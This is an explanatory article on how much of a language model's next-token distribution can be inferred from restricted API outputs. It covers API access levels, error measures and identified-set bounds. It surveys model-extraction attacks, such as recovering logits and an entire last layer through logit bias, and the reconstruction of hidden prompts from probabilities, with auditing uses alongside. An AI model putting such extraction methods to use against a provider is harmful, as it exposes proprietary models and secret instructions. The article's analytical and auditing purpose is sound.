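# How Much of a Language Model's Output Distribution Can Be Recovered from Restricted Outputs

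## Next-token distributions and what an API hides

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Meta's first LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model that supplies much of the evidence in later sections, has one of 151,936. The model therefore computes many thousands of probabilities for each token it generates, and someone who reads only the text sees none of them.

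Companies that sell access to a language model usually keep it on their own computers and let customers use it through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes requests from other programs. The API returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Outsiders have to infer the other probabilities. Some researchers have built attacks that recover them, and others have proved limits on what any attack can recover from a single response.

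### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of the model gives each token a raw score, its logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a vocabulary of V tokens with logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$, the probability of token i is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\exp(z_1) + \dots + \exp(z_V)}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far reads "The cat slept on the".

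| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| sofa | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| roof | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

The three exponentials add up to 11.107, and each token's probability is its exponential divided by that sum. The last column gives the natural logarithm of each probability, which is the form APIs usually report.

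Adding 5 to every logit makes them 7, 6 and 5. The exponentials grow to 1,096.6, 403.4 and 148.4, and their sum to 1,648.5, but the share of "mat" is still 0.665 and the other two shares are also unchanged. The same holds for any constant a, because exp(z + a) equals exp(a) times exp(z), and the factor exp(a) cancels from the numerator and denominator. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows geometrically that all the logit vectors along one diagonal line map to the same probability distribution.

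The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. The logit for "mat" is 1 higher than the logit for "sofa", so "mat" is e, or about 2.718, times as likely. The unknown constant doesn't matter when every logit is available, but it prevents us from recovering the probabilities from a partial list, because the denominator of softmax also includes the missing tokens.

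### Kinds of access

An API that returned all V logits would reveal the full next-token distribution. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, use this case only to introduce their attacks, because they knew of no production model that offered it. A complete list of log-probabilities would reveal just as much, since they differ from the logits only by a constant.

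APIs that return numbers typically apply top-K censoring, which means they give scores only for the K most likely tokens. If the scores are normalised log-probabilities, the user can convert them to probabilities and subtract their sum from 1 to get the hidden tail mass t, the total probability of the withheld tokens. With K = 2 in the example, the visible probabilities are 0.665 and 0.245, so "roof", the only hidden token, must have 0.090. In a real vocabulary, t is divided among tens of thousands of tokens. The user knows that none of them is more probable than the K-th visible token, but cannot tell how t is divided among them. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that t averaged 0.176 at K = 20 across 3,200 positions on a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained for school mathematics. This is one small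 model, and the figure may well differ for larger ones, but it shows that the top 20 of 151,936 tokens can leave a good deal of the probability hidden.

Top-K unnormalised scores reveal less. These are logits, known only up to an additive constant. In the example, the user might see 2 and 1, or equally 7 and 6. From either pair, the user learns that "mat" is 2.718 times as likely as "sofa" and that "roof" scores no higher than "sofa". The probability of "mat" could be anywhere from 0.576, if "roof" and "sofa" tie at 0.212 each, to about 0.731, if the logit of "roof" is extremely low. Without the total hidden probability, the user can't calculate the true probabilities even of the tokens shown. Nie and colleagues use this as their main setting because it is harder for an attacker, though they note that many production APIs return normalised scores.

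An API might return only the most likely token, without scores, but accept a logit bias, which is a number added to the logit of a token the user chooses. The user can then estimate the gap between two tokens' logits by varying the bias. If the API still returns "mat" when 0.9 is added to the logit of "sofa", but returns "sofa" when 1.1 is added, the gap is between 0.9 and 1.1. Further requests narrow that range. Carlini and colleagues studied this in 2024 as a restriction that providers might adopt in future.

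The least open API returns only sampled text, so each request gives one draw from the distribution. A user who sends the example prompt 1,000 times and counts the first tokens would estimate the probability of "mat" with a standard error of about 0.015. That is quite accurate, but rare tokens are harder to estimate. A token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million draws, and a token that never appears could have any sufficiently small probability. The counts also describe the model's own distribution only if the provider samples from it unaltered. Many reasoning models add a further difficulty because they produce hidden tokens before they answer. This hidden text differs between requests, so the counts for the visible answer average over many hidden texts.

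This order, from open to closed, ranks APIs by how much a single response reveals, and it can reverse over many requests. An API with K = 20 and no logit bias returns the same twenty numbers each time the user repeats the prompt. An API that shows only the top token but accepts a logit bias lets the user probe every token in the vocabulary, one at a time.

### What commercial APIs return in late 2026

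According to Carlini and colleagues, many providers in 2024 offered both top-K log-probabilities and logit bias on their best models. That has changed at both companies whose models they attacked.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort (how much work the model does before it answers) is not set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none", so they never return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept it. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for OpenAI's chat interface, gives 20 as the largest K and says that a response may contain fewer entries than the user requested. If the token the model produced falls outside the top 20, the API returns the placeholder −9999 instead of its log-probability.

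Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and dropped them from newer models within about a year. Dong (2025) announced the feature in July 2025 in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still gave a range of 1 to 20 for K that December. By April 2026, developers on Google's forum were asking in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* about a new error message saying that Gemini 3 and 3.1 did not support the setting. A user who posts as J_Kvt later asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. A reply said that the change was intended and that 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a reference page, though the error message agrees with it. The same user found that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash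 still returned log-probabilities.

Google has removed two related ways to study the distribution as well. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, its API ignores temperature, the setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before a token is sampled. The API also rejects requests in which the user has written the beginning of the model's answer. Writing that beginning is the obvious way to examine the distribution at a chosen point in the answer.

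Companies that host models for others can offer more access. For example, the chat interface of Weights & Biases, which serves models with downloadable weights, lists settings for log-probabilities, K and logit bias.

| Provider and models | Log-probabilities | Largest K | Logit bias | Does the bias change the returned values? | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | In the general reference, −100 to 100; support varies by model | No values to change | 25 November 2026; bias, 9 November 2026 |
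| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only at reasoning effort "none" | 20 | In the general reference, −100 to 100; support varies by model | Unspecified | 25 November 2026; K and bias, 9 November 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 3.x | No (forum reply) | None | No mention in the guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash | No values to change | August 2026; guide, 28 July 2026 |
| Weights & Biases: hosted models | Yes | No maximum listed | Yes | Unspecified | May 2026 |

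The column on whether the bias changes the returned values matters because, if the API computes log-probabilities after adding the bias, a user can lift a hidden token into the visible top K, read its score and subtract the effect of the bias. The interfaces in the attack by Carlini and colleagues worked this way. OpenAI currently says that the API adds the bias to the logits "prior to sampling", which could mean either before or after it computes the log-probabilities. An evaluator would have to test this by sending the same prompt with and without a bias and comparing the returned log-probabilities.

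With the OpenAI and Google models that return no log-probabilities, a user has only the text, plus logit bias where the model supports it. Top-K censoring still describes OpenAI's other GPT-6 models with reasoning switched off, and hosted models with downloadable weights. For models with downloadable weights, the censoring protects little, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and read all the logits.

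### Why people want the hidden part, and why providers withhold it

Google Cloud recommends using token probabilities to judge how confident a model is in its output and to find faults in an application. Ordinary uses like these usually need only the top few tokens. Uses that require the whole distribution are more contentious.

One reason to hide the full distribution is that a competitor could use it to train a rival product. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. From the text alone, the student learns only that "mat" came next. With the probabilities, it also learns that "sofa" would have been a reasonable choice and "roof" a poor one.

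Another use is to uncover hidden prompts. Businesses that build on a language model often place secret instructions before the customer's text. These instructions change the probabilities of the text that follows, so the probabilities contain information about the instructions. Finlayson and colleagues cite 2023 work by Morris and colleagues, who used a model's outputs to reconstruct prompts they could not see.

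Auditors can also use output distributions, because a customer who pays for one model can't directly check whether the provider has replaced or altered it. A model computes all its logits from a much shorter internal vector, whose length is the hidden width d, so its outputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible distributions. This part differs from model to model. Finlayson and colleagues showed on openly available models that it works as a signature, precise enough to match outputs to the model that produced them and to detect small changes in its parameters.

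One reason for providers to withhold full outputs is their size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and four bytes per number, every token of text would come with about 400 kilobytes of probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues think this is the likely reason, and that preventing misuse may be another. Protecting trade secrets certainly became a reason later. Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than 20 US dollars in queries, and after they disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make it harder. Finlayson and colleagues would prefer that providers leave such access open, because outside checks give customers grounds for trust. Both positions seem reasonable, but they conflict because competitors could study a model using the same numbers that customers need to verify it.

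### Copying outputs and copying abilities

"Stealing a model" can mean reproducing its outputs or only matching its performance. Carlini and colleagues, following earlier work on model extraction, call an attack high-fidelity if the copy gives nearly the same output as the original on every input. An attack that aims at accuracy needs only a copy that performs as well on some kind of task. For example, two models can both solve 45% of a set of problems but word their solutions quite differently.

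Nie and colleagues found that a student model can match its teacher's distribution closely and still miss much of the ability the teacher gained in training. Their teacher was Qwen3-0.6B after further training on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. The students started from the same base model. A student trained on the teacher's full logits closed 99% of the gap between the two distributions, by a measure defined in the next section, but gained only 56% of the teacher's added accuracy. A student trained on the teacher's written solutions, which any text-only API would supply, gained 96%. Another student, trained on top-K scores for general text, ended up further from the teacher's distribution than a model trained without any teacher, but still gained 28% of the added accuracy.

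These results cover only one small teacher and one subject, but they show that the assumption can fail in both directions. A provider worried about rivals copying a skill should test copies on tasks, because the distance between distributions may be misleading. Someone who wants the hidden probabilities, to audit a model or reconstruct a prompt, needs to measure that distance and decide how much an error on a very rare token should count.

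## Choosing how to measure the error of a reconstruction

Suppose an API shows the 20 most likely next tokens, and their probabilities add up to 0.95. The simplest way to reconstruct the full distribution is to give every hidden token a probability of zero and divide each visible probability by 0.95, so that the twenty add up to 1. A token with a true probability of 0.38 then gets 0.40. The total variation distance between the true distribution and this reconstruction is only 0.05, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(true ‖ reconstruction) is infinite, because the reconstruction gives zero probability to tokens that the model can produce.

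In what follows, p is the model's true next-token distribution and q is the reconstruction.

### Total variation distance

The TV distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

In the example, the visible tokens gain 0.05 in total and the hidden tokens lose 0.05. The differences add up to 0.10, so the TV distance is 0.05. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi et al., 2025) proves that if the kept tokens hold a share a of the probability, renormalising them always gives a TV distance of 1 − a, which is the hidden tail mass t. It also proves that keeping the K most likely tokens makes this distance as small as possible.

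TV is also the most that p and q can differ in the probability of an event, such as the next token being a number. At a TV distance of 0.05, the probability of any such event is off by at most five percentage points.

The TV distance determines how well anyone can tell the two distributions apart. Suppose a tester receives one token, drawn from p or q with equal probability, and has to guess which. The best possible strategy is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, as *A game of quantum advantage* (2020) explains. Here that is 0.525, barely better than a coin toss. The strategy is to answer "p" if the token is one of the hidden ones, which q never produces, and "q" otherwise. If the tester instead receives 100 independent tokens from the same distribution, the probability of a right guess rises to 0.997, because 100 draws from p include at least one hidden token 99.4% of the time. Someone who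 can send the same prompt many times can therefore tell p from q even when the TV distance for one token is small.

### KL divergence in both directions

A predictor's log-loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The KL divergence from p to q is the average extra log-loss of someone who predicts the model's tokens with q instead of p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

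KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Unlike TV, which cannot exceed 1, it adds up over a text. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that the KL divergence between two distributions over whole sequences is the sum of the expected divergences at each position, provided that the preceding text comes from p. An error of 0.05 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 200 tokens, which means the reconstruction typically gives the model's own text a probability about 22,000 times too low.

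Swapping p and q gives KL(q‖p), which averages over tokens drawn from the reconstruction q. It is large when q often produces tokens that are very unlikely under p, and it hardly depends on tokens that q leaves out. In the example, q is 1/0.95 times p on every token it can produce, so KL(q‖p) is −log 0.95, or 0.051 nats.

KL(p‖q) is infinite for the same reconstruction, because softmax gives every token a positive probability under p, while q assigns zero to the hidden tokens.

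### Top-1 agreement

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which p and q have the same most likely token. It matters to users who run a model at temperature zero, where the software always picks the top token.

This measure is useless for a direct reconstruction from top-K scores. The API shows the top token, so any reconstruction that keeps the visible tokens in order and gives no hidden token more probability than a visible one scores 100%, even at K = 1. The measure becomes informative when the copy is a separate model, such as a trained student, but it can still rank students differently from KL. Nie and colleagues trained one student that matched the teacher's top token at 81.0% of positions and another that matched it at 75.9%, although the second was much closer to the teacher in KL.

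For compressed copies of a model, TV is a good guide to how many top tokens change. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies with the 19 open models they came from. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average TV distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. The number of changes at a given KL varied fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared compression methods across different models and texts, the method with the lower KL changed more top tokens in 11% of cases, while the method with the lower TV did so in 1%. Compression disturbs all the logits a little, and these patterns need not hold for other kinds of error. The renormalised list, for example, has a TV distance of 0.05 but changes no top token.

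### Reserving probability for hidden tokens

An attacker can avoid the infinite error by assigning some probability to the hidden tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, as in Qwen3-0.6B, and the attacker spreads the missing 0.05 evenly over the 151,916 hidden ones. Real tails are far from even, so suppose also that 1,000 plausible hidden tokens actually share 0.049 equally and the other 150,916 share the remaining 0.001.

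| Reconstruction | TV | KL(q‖p), nats | KL(p‖q), nats | Same top token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalised, zero for hidden tokens | 0.050 | 0.051 | Infinite | Yes |
| 0.05 spread evenly over hidden tokens | 0.049 | 0.19 | 0.24 | Yes |

TV is almost the same for the two reconstructions, because nearly all the reserved probability is still on the wrong tokens. KL(q‖p) is lower for the renormalised list, since the even spread puts probability on tokens that the model almost never uses. Only KL(p‖q) shows the benefit of the reserve. Even if the model had put no probability on the hidden tokens, reserving 0.05 would have raised KL(p‖q) by only 0.051 nats.

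An attacker with normalised log-probabilities can reserve exactly t, but an attacker with unnormalised scores has to guess the amount. The minimax KL risk measures the error caused by not knowing t.

Researchers often save computation by restricting the KL divergence to the top tokens, which can hide these errors. Zucchet and Linderman describe two ways to do this. One is to renormalise both distributions over those tokens, which in the example would give the renormalised list a score of zero. The other is to group all other tokens into a single "tail bucket". This detects the missing 0.05, but gives the even spread a score of zero when its true KL(p‖q) is 0.24. For compressed models, Felicio found that using the full vocabulary typically raised the KL by only 0.3% compared with using the top 64 tokens and a bucket. A compressed model retains much of the original's tail, but in a reconstruction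 from censored scores the error lies in the tail, so an evaluator of censoring should use the whole vocabulary.

### Why a small TV distance doesn't guarantee a small KL

A small KL divergence does guarantee a small TV distance. Pinsker's inequality gives the bound:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$$

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.02 nats means that the TV distance is at most 0.1. Because TV is symmetric, the same bound holds for KL(q‖p). Above 2 nats the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, since TV is never greater than 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares Pinsker's inequality with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which bounds TV by the square root of 1 − exp(−KL) and is tighter above about 1.594 nats.

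A small TV distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (Sason, 2015) points out that the KL divergence can be infinite even when the TV distance is arbitrarily small, because TV depends on the difference between two probabilities and KL on their ratio. Suppose a token has a true probability of 0.01 and the reconstruction q gives it less and less, with the remainder going to the other tokens in proportion. The TV distance never exceeds 0.01, but KL(p‖q) grows without limit. It is 0.08 nats when q gives the token a probability of $10^{-6}$, 0.22 nats at $10^{-12}$, and 2.25 nats at $10^{-100}$.

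A finite limit returns if q gives every token at least some minimum probability $q_{\min}$. In terms of TV, Sason's bound is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) \le \log\left(1 + \frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)^2}{q_{\min}}\right)$$

This bound is very loose for a large vocabulary, because $q_{\min}$ is at most 1/V. For the even spread in the table, the bound is about 9.6 nats, while the actual KL is 0.24 nats. So anyone who needs the KL has to calculate it directly.

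### Typical error and worst-case error

All the figures so far compare one reconstruction with one known distribution. An evaluator can calculate them only with access to the true probabilities, for instance by running an open model and hiding part of its output. Evaluators usually then average the results over many prompts and positions. Averages can obscure a lot of variation, and the average KL(p‖q) becomes infinite if even one reconstruction assigns zero probability to a hidden token whose true probability is above zero.

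A worst-case measure is the reconstruction's largest error over the identified set, which is the set of all distributions consistent with the response. Computing it doesn't require knowing the true distribution.

A reconstruction's worst-case error can be much larger than its typical error. Nie and colleagues measured an average hidden tail mass of 0.176 on Qwen3-0.6B, which is also the average TV error of a renormalised list. If the API had returned unnormalised scores, the attacker could have built the same list, but its worst-case error would have averaged 0.908, the average TV diameter, U_K, over the same positions. This worst case requires all 151,916 hidden tokens to be as likely as the twentieth visible one, which does not happen in any useful language model.

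The scores alone do not rule out an error of 0.908. A provider would be wrong to quote that figure as the error an attacker should expect, because attackers also know roughly what language looks like. However, a low average error does not guarantee a low error on any particular prompt.

Querying more prompts doesn't by itself reduce the worst-case error. Nie and colleagues prove that if the attacker fixes the prompts in advance and assumes no connection between the distributions at different positions, the minimax risk for the average KL divergence across positions equals the average of the minimax risks at each position. In real models, the distributions are connected because the same parameters produce all of them.

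### KL closure

For trained students, Nie and colleagues report KL closure, the share of the gap to the teacher that a student has closed:

$$\text{KL closure} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)}{\mathrm{KL}(T\|B)}$$

Here T is the teacher, S is the student, and B is a baseline that had the same starting point as the student but no information from the teacher. A perfect copy of the teacher scores 100%, a student as far from the teacher as the baseline is scores 0%, and a student further away has a negative score.

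The result depends heavily on B, and the baselines in Nie and colleagues' experiments were at quite different distances from their teachers. The last column below shows the closure a hypothetical student would get in each experiment if it ended up 0.40 nats from the teacher.

| Teacher | KL from teacher to baseline, nats | Closure at 0.40 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on school mathematics | 1.037 | 61% |
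| Llama-3.2-1B, trained on WikiText | 0.647 | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on WikiText | 0.564 | 29% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with a smaller student | 0.559 | 28% |

The same remaining error could thus count as closing well over half the gap or little more than a quarter of it. The choice of baseline is also debatable. In the mathematics experiment, B was the base model after further training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The original base model would be a reasonable alternative, and it might well be closer to the teacher, which would lower every student's closure.

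Percentage scores become erratic when the gap between the 0% and 100% baselines is small. Anshumann and colleagues use a similar score based on language-modelling loss, in which a student trained without a teacher (loss 2.81) counts as 0% and one trained on the teacher's full distribution (loss 2.75) counts as 100%. A student trained on only the teacher's top three tokens did worse than both, with a loss of 3.04. Its score of −395% is so extreme mostly because the calculation divides by a gap of only 0.06.

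The evaluation text matters just as much. The student that closed 99% of the gap had trained on mathematics questions, but Nie and colleagues measured its closure on WikiText. They describe such values as sanity checks. The 99% figure shows that the student stayed close to the teacher on encyclopaedia prose, but it is weak evidence of how well the student matched the teacher partway through a mathematics solution. Closure figures should always be reported with the raw KL values, the baseline and the evaluation text.

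### Which measure for which question

An auditor who suspects that a provider has substituted another model needs to tell two distributions apart, and TV limits how well any test can do that. But the auditor often has only samples, and KL estimated from raw counts is infinite whenever a token appears in one sample but not the other. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is always finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. With about 120 one-word answers to requests such as naming a random number, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions were both 10.6%.

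The choice of prompt can matter more than the choice of measure. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. At temperature zero, a tiny change to the model can change which of the two appears. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text.

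But a large distance doesn't prove substitution, because honest providers also alter the distribution through temperature settings, repetition penalties and default instructions. TokenRhythm Technologies therefore calibrated the test in *API-TAIL* (2026) on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations in each of its four settings. The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a cheaper or older model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, but never detected it in one of the other three.

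If the aim is to imitate the likely tokens, average TV is the natural choice for sampled text and top-1 agreement for text generated at temperature zero. Both have a practical meaning in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them. A sampled draft token passes with probability exactly 1 − TV, as Felicio notes. At temperature zero, a draft token passes only if it matches the large model's top choice.

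KL(p‖q) over the whole vocabulary, computed on text that the model itself produced, is the right measure when the reconstruction needs to match rare tokens. But it weights each token by its true probability, so even a large error on a rare token adds little. If a token has a probability of one in a million and the reconstruction puts it a thousand times too low, that adds only about 0.000007 nats. An auditor who cares about one particular rare token should directly compare its log-probabilities under the model and the reconstruction.

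## Finding every distribution that fits one censored response

A pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support a new law. Of these, 380 say yes, 570 say no and 50 refuse to answer. If the pollster assumes that the 50 would have answered like everyone else, support is 40%. Without that assumption, support is between 38%, if all 50 oppose the law, and 43%, if all 50 support it. Manski (2003) proves in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that the width of such a range equals the share of missing answers, which is 5% here.

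Economists call this approach partial identification and have used it in some form for about a century. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes how they now apply it. The researcher first finds every value that fits the data alone, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each one narrows the range. The order matters because conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

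Nie and colleagues apply this approach to language models. The missing answers correspond to the hidden tail mass, and the identified set contains every next-token distribution that could have produced the API's response. An API response narrows the possibilities more than a poll with the same share of missing answers. A person who refused to answer the poll might have said yes or no, but the missing probability can belong only to hidden tokens, and none of these is more likely than the K-th visible one.

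Economists also separate identification from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. An API that returns only text creates a sampling problem, because enough draws would reveal the probability of any token. Top-K scores create an identification problem, because even if the scores are exact, repeating the prompt does not show how the remaining probability is divided among the hidden tokens.

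### The set for unnormalised scores

Suppose an API returns unnormalised scores for a set A of K tokens and hides the other M = V − K. The lowest visible score is τ. A full list of logits fits this response if it meets two conditions:

- Each visible token has the logit that the API returned.
- Each hidden token has a logit of at most τ.

Let $Z_A$ be the sum of exp(logit) over the visible tokens and Y the same sum over the hidden ones. Softmax divides every exponential by $Z_A + Y$, so the hidden tail mass is $t = Y/(Z_A+Y)$. The probability of a visible token v is

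$$p_v = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{Z_A + Y} = (1-t)\,\alpha_v, \qquad \alpha_v = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{Z_A}$$

The shares $\alpha_v$ are the numbers in the renormalised list from the previous section. They add up to 1 and depend only on the visible scores, so every distribution in the identified set has the same proportions among the visible tokens. As $t$ grows, all the visible probabilities shrink by the same factor.

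The second condition limits t. Each hidden token contributes at most exp(τ) to Y, so Y is at most M exp(τ), and t is at most

$$U_K = \frac{M\exp(\tau)}{Z_A + M\exp(\tau)}$$

In the earlier example with "mat", "sofa" and "roof", the user saw scores of 2 and 1, so $Z_A$ is 10.107, exp(τ) is 2.718 and M is 1. The formula gives 0.212, which is the probability of "roof" if it ties with "sofa".

### The largest distance within the set

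Nie and colleagues prove that $U_K$ is also the TV diameter, the largest TV distance between any two distributions in the set. Take two members of the set, p and q, with hidden tail masses t and s. On the visible tokens, p is $(1-t)\alpha_v$ and q is $(1-s)\alpha_v$. Because the shares add up to 1, the absolute differences on these tokens add up to |t − s|. On the hidden tokens, the absolute differences add up to at most t + s, a total they reach when p and q favour entirely different tokens. Therefore

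$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|t-s| + t + s\right) = \max(t,s) \le U_K$$

Two distributions attain this bound. One gives the hidden tokens zero probability, and the other makes every hidden token as likely as the K-th visible one. Their hidden tail masses are 0 and $U_K$, so the probability that the next token is hidden differs between them by $U_K$. Softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, but low enough logits bring it arbitrarily close, so Nie and colleagues include the limiting distributions in the set.

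Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $Z_A$ makes it easier to interpret:

$$U_K = \frac{M\alpha_K}{1 + M\alpha_K}$$

Here $\alpha_K$ is the K-th token's share of the visible probability. The diameter depends only on this share and the number of hidden tokens, M, and it exceeds one half when $\alpha_K$ is greater than 1/M. With 100,000 hidden tokens, any share above one in 100,000 is enough. If the API shows only one token, its share is 1 and the diameter is exactly 1 − 1/V, whatever the model's true distribution. An unnormalised score for a single token reveals only which token is most likely.

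In a response from a model with V = 100,000 and K = 20, the visible tokens might have total probability 0.95 and the twentieth token probability c = 0.0005. An API that returns unnormalised scores shows neither probability, but the user can calculate the twentieth token's share of the visible total, which is 0.0005/0.95, or about 0.00053. Multiplying this share by the number of hidden tokens, 99,980, gives 52.6, so $U_K$ is 52.6/53.6, or about 0.981.

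If the top token has a true probability of 0.38, its share is 0.40. From the scores alone, the user can conclude only that its probability is between 0.007 and 0.40.

### Normalised log-probabilities

With normalised log-probabilities, the user also knows t. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) uses this by taking the top 20 log-probabilities from OpenAI and DeepSeek and assigning the remaining probability to an artificial "other" token. The probabilities then add up to 1, but the split among the hidden tokens is still unknown.

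Any two distributions that fit a normalised response agree on every visible token, so they can differ only on the hidden tokens. Each gives the hidden tokens a total probability of t, so the TV distance between them is at most half of t + t, which is t. They reach that distance only if they put their hidden probability on separate groups of tokens. No hidden token can have a probability above c, so each group needs at least ⌈t/c⌉ tokens. The diameter is exactly t whenever M, the number of hidden tokens, is at least 2⌈t/c⌉.

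In the worked response, t is 0.05. Each group needs 100 tokens and there are 99,980 hidden tokens, so the diameter is 0.05. The two APIs differ by one number, the logarithm of the sum in softmax's denominator, and revealing it reduces the diameter almost twentyfold.

If few tokens are hidden, the diameter can be smaller than t. In the three-token example, "roof" is the only hidden token, so its probability must be t, and the diameter is 0.

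The limit c also narrows the range for particular events. Suppose the visible number tokens have a total probability of 0.30. Adding the whole hidden tail mass, as in the poll, gives a range of 0.30 to 0.35 for the probability that the next token is a number. But if only 40 hidden tokens are numbers, c limits their total probability to 0.02, and the range shrinks to 0.30 to 0.32. Molinari calls the narrower range the sharp identification region, because every value in it fits everything the user knows. The wider range is an outer region, which is easier to calculate and still certain to contain the true probability.

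### Why a guess in the middle doesn't halve the error

An attacker's best single guess at the distribution may be wrong by more than half the diameter of the set. *Reduced Order Modeling and Applications to Inverse State Estimation* (2026), a work on reconstructing physical systems from measurements, calls the guess with the smallest worst-case error the Chebyshev centre of the set. Its worst-case error is the set's radius. *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries* (2025) explains that the radius is always between half the diameter and the whole diameter. It is at least half because any guess must be at least that far from one of two distributions that are a full diameter apart. It is at most the diameter because the attacker can guess any member of the set, and no other member is farther away than that.

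For normalised log-probabilities, the radius is almost the whole diameter. Suppose the attacker keeps the visible probabilities and spreads t evenly, so that each hidden token gets t/M. The worst case is that all of t is really on t/c tokens with a probability of c each. The guess is then too low by c − t/M on each of these tokens, and the TV distance is the sum of these shortfalls:

$$\frac{t}{c}\left(c - \frac{t}{M}\right) = t\left(1 - \frac{t}{cM}\right)$$

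In the worked response, the guess assigns each hidden token a probability of 0.0000005, and the worst-case error is 0.05 × (1 − 0.001), or 0.04995. A renormalised list, which assigns the hidden tokens zero probability, has an error of exactly 0.05. The even spread therefore lowers the worst-case error by only 0.00005.

No other guess can do better. Suppose a guess gives hidden tokens a total probability of s. The 100 hidden tokens to which it gives the least probability together get at most 100/99,980 of s, or about 0.1%. The true distribution could put all 0.05 of its hidden probability on these 100 tokens. If s is 0.05 or less, the guess underestimates their total by at least 0.04995. If s is greater than 0.05, the guess puts more than 0.04995 on other hidden tokens, whose true probability is zero. The TV distance is at least 0.04995 in both cases. The same argument proves the general formula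 when t/c is a whole number. Otherwise, the radius is very slightly smaller.

The 99,980 hidden tokens contain 999 separate groups of 100, any of which might have the whole 0.05. No guess can be halfway to all of these possibilities at once, although a guess halfway between two distributions would halve the error if those were the only two possibilities.

With unnormalised scores, the attacker also has to choose how much probability to reserve for hidden tokens. Suppose the attacker reserves s and spreads it evenly. If the hidden tokens really have no probability, the error is s. If n of them tie with the twentieth visible token and the rest have almost none, the hidden tail mass is $n\alpha_K/(1+n\alpha_K)$, and the guess falls short of it by

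$$\frac{n\alpha_K}{1+n\alpha_K} - \frac{ns}{M}$$

The attacker wants the value of s at which the largest possible shortfall equals s. For the worked response, this is about 0.772, and the worst case has roughly 13,800 tokens tied with the twentieth. The radius is therefore 0.772, compared with half a diameter of 0.491. More generally, if $U_K$ is at most one half, reserving half of it does halve the worst-case error. Above one half, the radius for a large vocabulary is very close to

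$$\frac{U_K}{\left(\sqrt{U_K} + \sqrt{1-U_K}\right)^2}$$

Reserving 0.772 would be a poor choice in practice. The true hidden tail mass here is 0.05, so the guess would have an error of at least 0.72, compared with 0.05 for the renormalised list. An attacker who wants the best guarantee against every distribution in the set must allow for some very implausible ones.

| Worked response | Unnormalised scores | Normalised log-probabilities |
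|---|---|---|
| Possible hidden tail mass | 0 to 0.981 | 0.05 |
| Possible probability of the top token | 0.007 to 0.40 | 0.38 |
| TV diameter | 0.981 | 0.05 |
| Worst-case TV error of the renormalised list | 0.981 | 0.05 |
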